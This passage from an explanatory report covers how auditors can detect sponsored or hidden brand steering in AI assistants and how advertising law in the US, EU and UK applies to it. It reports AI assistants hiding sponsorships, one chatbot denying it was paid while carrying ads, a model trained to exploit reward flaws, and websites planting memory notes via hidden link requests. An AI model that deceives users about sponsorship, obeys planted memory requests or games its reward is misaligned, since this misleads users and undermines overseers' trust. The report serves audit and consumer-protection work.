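Repeating a prompt in the same words shows only how the assistant responds to that wording. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording matters, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic that could search the web. It measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands recommended in both, divided by the number recommended in either.

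When the researchers repeated a question exactly, the overlap was 0.50 to 0.61. When they reworded it without changing the meaning, for instance from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer relationship software), the overlap fell to 0.29. That is slightly lower than the 0.33 overlap between the two companies' models on an identical question. Adding a country or a more specific need reduced it to about 0.14. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The researchers work at Unusual, a vendor in this field, and their results count against rival products that track brands with a few fixed questions.

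Parikh found much more stability. When he reworded his request for a recommendation in two ways, the most common brand across 14 models stayed the same in at least 34 of 39 categories. The two results are compatible because Parikh looked only at the top brand across many models, which averages out a good deal of variation. Jack and colleagues compared whole sets of brands, and in their tests a new wording could also change the search results. An auditor should therefore ask the questions in many different wordings and use the same wordings with and without the suspected influence.

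Audits also need to control for the order of the options. In the skincare experiments in *Incumbent Advantage*, a product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in ranking, compared with 1.2% for its brand. If the suspected brand were always listed first, auditors could easily mistake a position effect for a brand preference.

An auditor who supplies the product list can attach different brand names to the same description. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name. The auditor can measure how strong the model's preference is by making a rival product gradually cheaper or better rated until the model recommends it instead.

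Even a strong result needs to be compared with results for other brands. When Chu and Hou repeated their tests with batteries and cables, an unknown brand with a slightly higher rating beat Duracell in 67% of trials but beat the cable maker Anker in only 43%, although nobody had told the models to favour Anker. Swapping names also can't reveal a preference that affects which products the assistant finds, because the auditor has already chosen the products.

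### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in 20% of its answers without the suspected influence, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. By convention, the audit should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The number of answers needed in each group, with and without the influence, is then approximately

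n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 answers per group. For a rise from 20% to 22%, it gives 7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a rise one fifth as large takes over twenty times as many answers. A two-point rise could still be well worth paying for, since it means 20,000 extra recommendations per million relevant conversations.

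Żatuchin's simulations give a much smaller number, 15 to 25 repeats per group, but for a large effect, defined as a Cliff's delta of at least 0.474. Cliff's delta is the chance that an answer from one group has a higher value than an answer from the other, minus the chance that it has a lower one. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a brand appears, it equals the difference between the two rates. A rise from 20% to 30% is therefore an effect of 0.10, which is usually classed as negligible. Several published audits used five repeats per question, so a comparison on any one question would nearly always miss a rise of this size.

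The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other. Suppose the auditor asks each wording ten times, uses different wordings in the two groups, and finds a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same wording. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 290 to about 1,070. Using the same wordings in both groups avoids much of this increase because differences between wordings largely cancel out.

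Auditors can usually afford these tests if they have access to a provider's API, which lets software send questions to a model. Żatuchin assumes an average price of half a cent per call. At that price, the 580 answers needed to detect a ten-point rise cost about $3, and the 13,000 needed to detect a two-point rise cost about $65.

But an API can behave differently from the product that shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) took 117 product questions from real users and sent each one to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to the matching APIs. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of the sites they cited, and Gemini's shared 15%. The researchers chose API models to resemble those on the websites but could not confirm that the models were the same.

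Auditing the website directly is slower, and the website's answers vary even more. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, the overlap between the products it recommended was only 0.18. This figure is somewhat too low because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews.

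### Testing many brands at once

An auditor who doesn't know which company might be paying has to test many brands. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 20 brands that nobody has promoted would produce one false alarm on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 brands, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 550 answers per group instead of 290. With 1,000 combinations of brand and question, it takes about 890 answers per group for each question. The same answers can be used to test every brand, so the correction requires far fewer additional answers than looking for a smaller effect.

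Alternatively, the auditor can use one set of answers to find suspicious brands and a fresh set to test only those. The fresh set is essential because the brand that stands out most among 1,000 combinations probably does so partly by chance. Auditors should also report every test they ran. If they try many brands, questions and assistants but publish only the most striking result, readers can't judge how likely it is to be a false alarm.

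A real shift towards one brand will also make others appear less often, since most answers name only a few brands. Several statistically significant results may therefore have a single cause.

### Accounts that differ in one respect

A planted note affects only the account that holds it, so an auditor can measure its effect by comparing two accounts. The auditor sets up both with the same notes, adds the suspicious note to one, and sends both the same questions. The note's effect is the difference in how often the assistant recommends the brand in each account.

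Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, worked out this design for the social network X. They ran 1,120 accounts there for 24 days in November 2024. AI agents operated the accounts, following 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. The quantity of interest was

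Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is what the account saw, such as the share of political posts, E is its average, s₁ and s₀ are the two versions of the visible detail, and π is the persona's behaviour, which stays the same. Ordinary comparisons between, say, older and younger users change s and π together. With an assistant, auditors can keep π fixed more easily, because they can send exactly the same text from each account.

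Changing these details made little difference on average across all accounts, but it affected particular personas in different directions. An audit of an assistant could similarly miss steering if it looked only at averages. If a provider promoted an expensive brand to wealthy users and a cheap one to poor users, each brand's average recommendation rate might hardly change.

The comparison also needs a control for the effect of having any notes at all. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents adapt to individual users, replaced each user's history with someone else's of the same length. The models then performed about as well as with no history, so their improvement with the real history came from its content. For a suspected planted note, the natural control is the same note with a rival's name in it. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) also recommends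 comparing the assistant's stored summary with the full records behind it. In one of its datasets, the summary was better than no history but lost useful information, so poor note-taking may cause some biased advice.

Test accounts may not resemble real ones. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, models without user history named Tesla in 93% of answers, compared with 35% for the real accounts. An auditor who took the 93% as the baseline would have concluded that something was steering users away from Tesla. Both models are now old, but personalisation is no less common. The paper recommends that providers give auditors anonymised or synthetic user profiles to make test accounts more realistic.

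An auditor could use pairs of accounts to compare a free plan that carries ads with a paid plan that doesn't, but this comparison is weaker because the plans may also differ in which model they use or how much it reasons. If the assistant saves notes about the auditor's questions, repeated testing gradually makes the accounts stop being comparable, so the auditor must reset them or use many pairs. Comparing two accounts also can't reveal a preference in the weights or system prompt that both share.

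### Software that looks for advertising

Another approach examines the text of the answers. Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, had GPT-4 insert advertisements into answers from two search assistants, Microsoft Copilot and YouChat. They then trained small language models, which reliably recognised the altered answers. Such a model could run on the user's device and highlight or block the advertisements. But the models also flagged some unaltered answers, especially when the assistant had copied text from a brand's official website.

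A detector trained on one model's advertisements may have learned to recognise that model's writing patterns rather than advertising itself. A seller could evade such a detector by switching to another model. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) therefore provides tests that vary the advertising style or the model writing the advertisements.

In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) tried to separate product recommendations the user had requested from those the chatbot introduced. GPT-4, given one example of each kind, classified 86.4% of 630 conversations correctly. A model of about 400 megabytes, small enough for a personal device, classified 78.6% correctly. A language model had written all the conversations, so accuracy on real ones could be lower.

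That distinction is useful when a chatbot brings up a product during a conversation about homework, but it helps little when someone asks which laptop to buy, because they have requested a recommendation whether or not the one they get is biased.

A detector is unreliable on single answers when hidden advertising is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers contain hidden advertising, and a detector correctly classifies about 86% of answers of either kind. It would flag about 26 of the 30 but also about 136 of the other 970, so most flags would be wrong. The detector could still help an auditor compare two groups of answers, since false alarms should be about as common in both.

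These programs look for promotional text, but steering may not produce any. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the bookshop assistants did much of their steering by giving the other books flat descriptions. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer about retirement that subtly favours actively managed funds over index funds. They point out that most existing measures of answer quality detect false statements but not missing alternatives. To detect omissions, an auditor could list in advance the options a good answer should cover, then count how often each is missing with and without the suspected influence.

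### Notes, links and logs

Sometimes an auditor can find the source of the influence directly and needs far fewer answers from the assistant. A user can read the assistant's saved notes, and a company can use a search query published by Microsoft to find employees who clicked on links containing memory requests. If a note calls a financial blog a trusted source, and the browser history contains a link with a request to save exactly that, the note almost certainly came from the link. Deleting the note and repeating the question would then show whether the note affected the answer.

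This evidence is limited to what the product shows, and ChatGPT's memory summary may be incomplete. People who run an agent on their own computer can gather more complete evidence because they can keep the full text of its notes and of every reply from its tools.

The list of sources under an answer is also incomplete. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that a search through ChatGPT's API returned 37 pages per question on average, while the answer cited only three. The uncited pages may have influenced the recommendation. By recording the data sent to their browser, the researchers also captured some search activity and product information that the ChatGPT website didn't display, but they could not observe how the search system had selected its results.

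### Looking inside the model

A preference in a model's weights leaves no note or link to find, but an auditor with access to the weights can measure it more efficiently. Parikh read the probabilities that open models gave to each brand, which replaced hundreds of sampled answers with a single calculation. In one of the models, the probabilities did not match the written answers, so an auditor should check both.

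*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known test of whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. One supposed flaw was that recipes scored better if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

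The objective in that test was not commercial. The habit of adding chocolate looks rather like product promotion, but it was one of dozens of odd habits with a common explanation, so the teams had many clues. A paid preference for one brand could be a single small change among hundreds of ordinary brand preferences, and it might be less strange than chocolate in a savoury dish. The teams' success therefore shows how much access helps but is a poor guide to how often auditors would find a sponsored brand.

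### Asking the assistant

A user can ask whether an assistant is favouring a sponsor. An admission is a good reason to investigate, but a denial is very weak evidence that the assistant is impartial. The assistant generates its reply the same way as any other text, and it may have no information about the influence. A model can't look up who chose its training data, and it may have received a paid search result without a label. If the system prompt tells it to hide a sponsorship, it may well obey. One of the chatbots in Tang and colleagues' experiment denied being paid to advertise while it was carrying advertisements.

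Models can also be wrong about simpler facts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the ChatGPT website without an account, and it didn't show which model they were using. When they asked, ChatGPT gave the name gpt-5.6-luna, but they didn't rely on this because they couldn't verify it. An admission can be false too, especially in reply to a leading question, since the model may just be agreeing with the user.

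The reasons a model gives for a choice are hardly better evidence. In one of Chu and Hou's tests, models chose the famous brand over a better product 21 times. Their explanations contained no product features beyond those in the prompt, which Chu and Hou took as a sign that the models had not drawn on remembered product details. But a model could be influenced by a name it recognises and still explain its choice using only the listed features.

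Asking an assistant about products is more useful than asking about its motives, because the user can check the answers elsewhere. For example, the user can ask which alternatives the assistant left out and how much they cost.

### From a measured bias to its cause

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant recommends Brand X in 35% of its answers and a comparable assistant does so in 20%. The difference could be due to a payment, a planted page or an accident of training. Assistants often differ even without a sponsor. In Żatuchin's study of 250 questions, the three systems disagreed on about four in ten.

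An auditor can narrow down the cause of a preference by removing one possible source at a time. If the preference disappears when memory is off, a saved note is the likely cause. If it remains in the bare model, without search or a system prompt, it probably comes from the weights. The table lists a test for each possible source and the records that would confirm the result.

| Possible source | Test | Records that would settle it |
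|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ask the same model outside the operator's service | Dated versions of the prompt, with the author and reason for each change |
| Saved note | Delete the note, or put a rival's name in it, and ask again | The message, page or link that led the assistant to save it |
| Web pages and tools | Turn off search or the tool and ask again | Everything the assistant received, how the system ranked it, and any payment that affected the ranking |
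| Weights | Compare copies of the model from before and after the suspect training | The training data, who supplied or selected them, and why |

These tests can mislead when they change more than one thing at once. Moving from a website to an API, for example, may change the model, the search system and the standing instructions. Comparisons over time have a similar weakness, because a provider can alter the system without changing the model's name. A sudden rise in recommendations for Brand X on the day its maker signed a contract would be much stronger evidence of steering if rival brands and other assistants showed no such change.

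Finding where a preference was introduced doesn't establish who wanted it there. A line in a system prompt that recommends a product may result from a sponsorship deal or from a manager's honest opinion of it. Training data that favour a brand may come from a bribed contractor or from another model whose outputs already favoured it.

If a provider acknowledges an arrangement, the best test is for the provider to turn it off in a random share of conversations and compare the recommendations. ChatGPT's advertising would be an obvious candidate, since outsiders can't test whether it influences the answers. Morosini and colleagues note that experiments run by platforms provide the strongest evidence of this kind but are rare and depend on the company's willingness. Outsiders may now have more leverage in the European Union. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission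 designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers a right to request data.

A secret arrangement is harder to test, because a provider that hides a deal can also leave it out of the experiment. Investigators would then need contracts, payment records and internal messages. They could get some of these without the provider, since a company that paid for recommendations should have recorded the payment in its own accounts.

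## Advertising disclosure law

Investigators usually need legal powers to obtain contracts and payment records, and a regulator can use these powers only if a company may have broken a law. None of the main consumer laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom mentions paid recommendations by AI assistants, but all three jurisdictions prohibit disguised advertising. The table shows the status of the relevant rules in December 2026.

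| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| US: section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | In force |
| US: endorsement guides (16 CFR Part 255) | Last revised in 2023; official guidance, not binding by itself |
| US: policy statement on steering AI outputs | Proposed in July 2026 |
| US: AI AGENT Act | Senate bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force; the Digital Fairness Act would replace it |
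| EU: Digital Services Act | In force |
| EU: AI Act, ban on manipulation (Article 5) | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU: Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Consumer rules in force since April 2025 |

### Deception in American law

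Section 5 of the FTC Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out a fact can meet this test. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

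In 2015 the FTC explained how this applies to ads that look like the articles or videos around them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Enforcement Statement, Business Guide on Native Advertising* (2015), such an ad is deceptive if it misleads people into believing the content is impartial or doesn't come from the advertiser. Materiality is seldom hard to show in these cases because, as the FTC notes in its advice to businesses, knowing that something is an ad affects how much people believe it and whether they read it at all.

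The FTC's endorsement guides cover praise that appears to come from someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight people give the praise, the connection must be disclosed in a way that is difficult to miss. The guides set out the FTC's interpretation of section 5, so in court the FTC would still have to prove a breach of section 5 itself.

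Search engines are the closest precedent for assistants. In letters in 2002 and 2013, FTC staff told search companies that people expect results to be ranked by relevance, so the companies must make paid results clearly distinguishable. In the 2013 letter, staff added that a voice service should read the disclosure aloud and that the same principle would apply to future forms of search. In a 2023 article, FTC staff extended the principle to generative AI, advising companies to tell people when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. Neither the letters nor the article is binding, and the FTC has apparently not yet brought a case over paid recommendations in a chatbot's answers.

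The FTC's latest proposal on chatbots concerns answers shaped by "ideological objectives", including training that teaches chatbots not to discriminate against particular groups, according to Rozen and Godoy (2026) in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Fentonmiller (2026) explains the FTC's theory in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*. Companies market their assistants as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers possible, and steering the answers towards an objective that users don't expect is probably deceptive unless the company discloses it. Secret commercial steering would fit this theory at least as well as ideological steering.

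Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores the First Amendment's protection of speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also want the FTC to withdraw it and focus on protecting consumers. These objections are much weaker when applied to the regulation of undisclosed advertising. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and they give misleading advertising none.

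Enforcement is weaker than the broad wording of section 5 suggests. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to get refunds for consumers. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, though many can sue under state laws. A competitor that loses sales can sue for false advertising under federal trademark law.

### What European law already prohibits

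The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers anything a business does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Under one of its rules, hiding the commercial purpose of a message is misleading unless that purpose is already apparent from the context. An authority relying on this rule must also show that the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

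Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove an effect on consumers. Point 11 bans editorial content in the media that a business has paid for without making this clear. Point 11a, added in 2019, bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that payment under point 11 can be any benefit with an economic value, not just money. That makes it harder to avoid the rule by changing the form of payment, as Indian insurance agents did when they switched to products with undisclosed commissions.

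The Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on advertising, but they fit assistants badly. Article 26 requires each ad to show in real time that it is an ad, who is behind it, who paid for it and the main reasons the user is seeing it. Article 27 requires companies to explain how their recommender systems rank content. Both articles apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do this.

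ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine at the end of August brings additional duties, including keeping a public archive of its ads, offering an option without profiling for each recommender system, and assessing risks to consumer protection. These duties begin four months after the company receives notice, so around the end of December. They fit ChatGPT imperfectly, because the Act defines "advertisement" and "recommender system" in terms of online platforms, and an answer that ChatGPT writes from its weights without searching the web doesn't look much like a search result. A more basic rule in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers online services in general and requires commercial messages to be clearly identifiable.

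The AI Act adds little protection for ordinary purchases. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Persuading someone to read a different novel would not meet that threshold, but steering their retirement savings into an expensive fund might, although the Act's preamble excludes common and legitimate advertising practices. Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which ChatGPT's users already know, but doesn't require companies to disclose a sponsor. Goodwin (2025) concludes that the Act imposes minimal obligations on most chatbots.

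### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is the first of these measures to deal directly with paid promotion by AI assistants. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. It would keep the directive's existing prohibitions, including those in Annex I, and add new rules for digital markets.

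Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm all contracts, some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a purchase, or there is a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier. A consumer could therefore let an agent funded by subscriptions buy groceries unsupervised, but one that earns commissions would have to ask before each affected purchase.

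The words "any conflict of interest" make this broader than the existing rules on paid ranking, because they could cover an assistant that proposes its own provider's products without outside payment. However, the article concerns contracts that an agent proposes, so it appears not to cover an assistant that only recommends running shoes, which the user then buys in a shop. Financial services are also excluded.

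Article 10 could reach further. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it prohibits any business from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the older directive. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain cross-border breaches.

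The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law enters into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

### The United Kingdom's 2024 Act

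British law began as a copy of the European directive and remains close to it. The 2024 Act prohibits messages that hide their commercial purpose and keeps the outright ban on undisclosed paid editorial content. But its list of banned practices has no equivalent of point 11a, which the EU added as the UK was leaving. The British regulator would therefore normally have to show that failing to disclose a paid ranking was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

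The UK has the stronger enforcement powers, however. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### A labelled ad below the answer

Labeled ads, such as ChatGPT's, are lawful in all three jurisdictions if people can notice and understand the label. The advertiser is responsible for what the ad claims about its product, and the AI provider is responsible for how the ad appears. To show that a label is inadequate, a regulator would typically use evidence of what ordinary users saw and understood, such as a survey or an experiment.

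A label can satisfy the law without changing anyone's choice, because disclosure law gives people information and leaves them free to ignore it. The labels in the bookshop experiment could therefore be adequate even though shoppers mostly kept choosing sponsored books. It is less clear how many people must understand a label for it to be adequate, and the answer may be different for a conversation than for a page of search results.

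A provider that promises ads don't influence answers, as OpenAI does, takes on a separate legal risk. The promise is a factual claim about its product, and if it were false, it would probably be deceptive however clearly the ads were labelled. An American regulator would have to prove that the claim was false, and would need internal records or an experiment in which the company turned the advertising arrangement off for some users. European authorities have an advantage because the directive lets them require a business to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate. They could ask OpenAI for that experiment without first proving that anything was wrong.

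### A paid preference inside the answer

Existing law very probably prohibits a provider from taking money to favour a brand in its answers without telling users. In a similar case in 2020, the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, called its rankings objective while selling the top places to lenders. The company agreed to pay $350,000. The same reasoning would largely apply to a paragraph of advice instead of a ranked list.

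The provider or operator would be liable, and the seller that paid could be too. The lack of an instruction to hide the arrangement would not be a defence. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, models that mentioned a sponsor's flight usually left out the sponsorship. An operator whose assistant did this would have misled its customers, whether or not it meant to. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the FTC's position as holding companies responsible for what their autonomous agents do.

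A regulator would have to prove that the AI company was paid, that it didn't adequately disclose the payment and, outside the European blacklist, that the omission mattered to consumers. This is easier than an outside auditor's task. In the earlier example of a brand that went from 200 recommendations to 350, nobody could tell which 150 were extra. If a contract promised the brand more recommendations, a regulator wouldn't need to, because the AI company should have disclosed the payment in all 350.

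The main uncertainty in Europe is whether an assistant's answer counts as a search result under point 11a. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology produces it, which favours a broad reading. An assistant that searches several shops and recommends three laptops does much the same job as a search engine. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that suggests a brand of vitamins when a user complains of tiredness. If point 11a doesn't apply, the authority must rely on the rule against hidden commercial purposes and show a likely effect on the average consumer.

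Another reason affiliate commissions may fall outside point 11a is that they may not involve a payment for a higher ranking. Most of the paid links that Pouryousef and colleagues found in agents' tools earn a commission but may not change the order of the products. The American guides are stricter because they require disclosure of any connection that could affect how much people trust the recommendation, even if the recommendation would have been the same without the connection.

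Acme's shop assistant probably needs no label on Acme's own site, where its preference for Acme's products is obvious. If a user reaches it through an ad in ChatGPT, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would notice that they were no longer talking to ChatGPT.

### A website that plants a note

The obvious defendant is a company that puts a hidden memory request behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The button offers a summary but also promotes the company in later conversations, which the reader has no reason to expect. The company could argue that the request was visible in the web address and the input box. This defence is weak in American law, because the FTC judges the overall impression and doesn't accept that details few people read can correct a misleading button.

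Under the European directive, the authority would have to show that the practice could affect a consumer's decision. The Court of Justice defines such decisions broadly, and in 2013 it included the decision to enter a shop. It might therefore be enough that a consumer later visited the company's website because the assistant called it a trusted source. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would make the case simpler, since the button is part of an online interface and is likely to deceive.

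The evidence is unusually good because the link contains both the instruction and the company's name. Microsoft identified 31 companies from the links alone. An authority wouldn't have to prove that a particular user lost money, only that the practice was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. The case would be harder if an assistant had picked up the note from an ordinary page of praise that contained no instruction, because praising one's own products is normal marketing.

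The law is unsettled on whether the assistant's provider is also liable. The provider received no payment and is in some sense a victim. But the FTC has long treated inadequate data security as an unfair practice, and it could make the same argument against a provider that did nothing after Microsoft publicised these links. It would have to show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, which would be difficult if consumers only ended up choosing a slightly worse product.

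The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also opposed holding AI companies responsible for what others do with their products. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service, because its customers could use it to create fake reviews. A provider could make a similar argument about planted notes, although its own assistant saves the note and gives the advice.

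### A preference that nobody paid for

Models prefer Brooks to Nike and Ally Bank to Chase, and as far as anyone knows, nobody paid for these preferences. Disclosure law requires no disclosure here, because there is no advertiser or commercial relationship to reveal. The preferred company isn't liable either, since it did nothing to create the preference.

The provider could still be liable for what it says about its assistant. If it advertises impartial advice but knows from its own tests that the assistant gives one bank an undeserved advantage, the advertising may be misleading. A regulator would have to prove what the company promised and that the bias was large enough to matter. In practice, it would also have to prove that the bias wasn't just a reasonable opinion about which bank is better. This is the hardest part, because nobody can say what share of recommendations Ally Bank ought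 to receive.

The FTC's proposed statement could make cases about accidental preferences easier if it treats any unexpected influence on answers as deceptive. But an accidental preference is not an objective that anyone steered the model towards, and a rule broad enough to include it would apply to every assistant on the market. Free-speech objections would also be stronger than in a case about paid advertising.

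Zac and Gal note that traditional doctrine focuses on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertising, so it fits poorly when an assistant influences people by choosing which products to show and how to describe them. They still think regulators can use existing consumer law against subtle steering, and competition law if assistants systematically favour established companies. Li, Yi and Chen (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) are more pessimistic about European law. They argue that regulators focus on factual accuracy and so miss answers that are fluent and correct but still reinforce a bias.

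The least settled version of this case involves the provider's own products. Anthropic's models usually recommend Claude, apparently without anyone arranging it. No outside company paid, but Anthropic gains from each recommendation. Users may expect this bias, much as Acme's customers do. They are less likely to expect it when they ask about investing in an AI company without mentioning Claude.

### Whether one label can last for months

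If an assistant tells a new user once that some of its recommendations are sponsored, then promotes a brand for a year without repeating the notice, the disclosure would very probably be inadequate in both the United States and the EU. Under FTC guidance on online advertising, companies should put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies and repeat it when they repeat the claim. A reasonable consumer who asks about headphones in November can't be expected to remember a notice from January, and that notice didn't identify which brands had paid.

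European rules also require disclosure in or with each ad. Point 11 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's blacklist requires paid editorial content to be identifiable as paid in the content itself, and Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide information with each ad they show each user. The Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to disclose advertising in every communication and agents to disclose a conflict each time they propose an affected contract.

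Repeated disclosure is technically simple for a sponsored note in memory. The assistant could store the sponsor's name with the note and show it whenever the note contributes to an answer. A preference in the model's weights is much harder to label because the provider can't tell which recommendations result from the payment. The provider would have to label every recommendation of the brand, including those the assistant would have made anyway.

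An assistant can also keep favouring a sponsor after the sponsor stops paying. If the contract expires in June but the preference remains in the weights until the developer replaces the model in December, the recommendations in between still result from the payment, so users have the same reason to want to know about it. Existing rules don't clearly settle whether the provider must keep disclosing the payment, and a provider could reasonably argue that it no longer has a commercial relationship with the brand.

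People who see the same notice before every purchase may stop reading it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the Digital Fairness Act but criticises it for leaving too much to users. A ban on paid preferences in answers would avoid this problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes one, along with independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who improve advertising and those who make models serve human interests.

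### Whether existing law is enough

Technology companies generally say that existing EU law is sufficient. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the new Act is meant to prevent, but Goutbeek disagrees. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) cites the directive's bans on deceptive practices, the consent rules in data protection law and the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design. For the advertising industry, Talavera de la Esperanza (2025), in *The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's Simplification Paradox*, questions how new rules fit with the EU's promise to simplify regulation.

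These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but their argument is fairly strong for paid preferences. General rules against deception don't depend on the technology used, and the FTC needed no new statute to act against LendEDU. A detailed law can also become outdated quickly, and it is already unclear whether one written around search results in 2019 applies to chatbots.

Consumer groups and several legal scholars disagree. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* that current law doesn't adequately address unfair practices online. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) describes a paper in which the legal scholar Christoph Busch called for explicit rules on AI agents, partly because unclear law also harms the companies that build them. The DSA Observatory (2026) proposes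 widening the definition of a commercial practice to include all the influences and designs that people encounter online. This definition would extend well beyond advertising and could cover an AI assistant's preferences even if nobody paid for them.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Digital manipulation* objects that existing law judges practices by their effect on an average consumer who is informed and rational, which is unrealistic when a system adapts to each person. It also objects that the consumer or the authority usually has to prove wrongdoing. In a European consultation, 58% of respondents supported reversing the burden of proof where it is disproportionately difficult to show what a business did.

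A secret preference in an assistant is hard to prove because the provider holds the prompts, the training records and the contracts. Existing prohibitions cover most paid steering, so a duty to keep these records and produce them on request would probably achieve more than another ban. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced by the American senator Mark Warner, would create part of this duty. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would require providers of shopping agents to keep auditable records, avoid self-dealing and not use customers' data for advertising, and would let the FTC remove providers that fail to comply from a register.

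The bill would not solve the problem of outside sellers influencing agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents once they can no longer easily influence the people who use them, and thinks it may be difficult to distinguish legitimate persuasion from interference. A page written to appeal to an agent could be honest marketing unless it contains a hidden instruction to remember the seller.

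## Duties of financial advisers and whether they reach assistants

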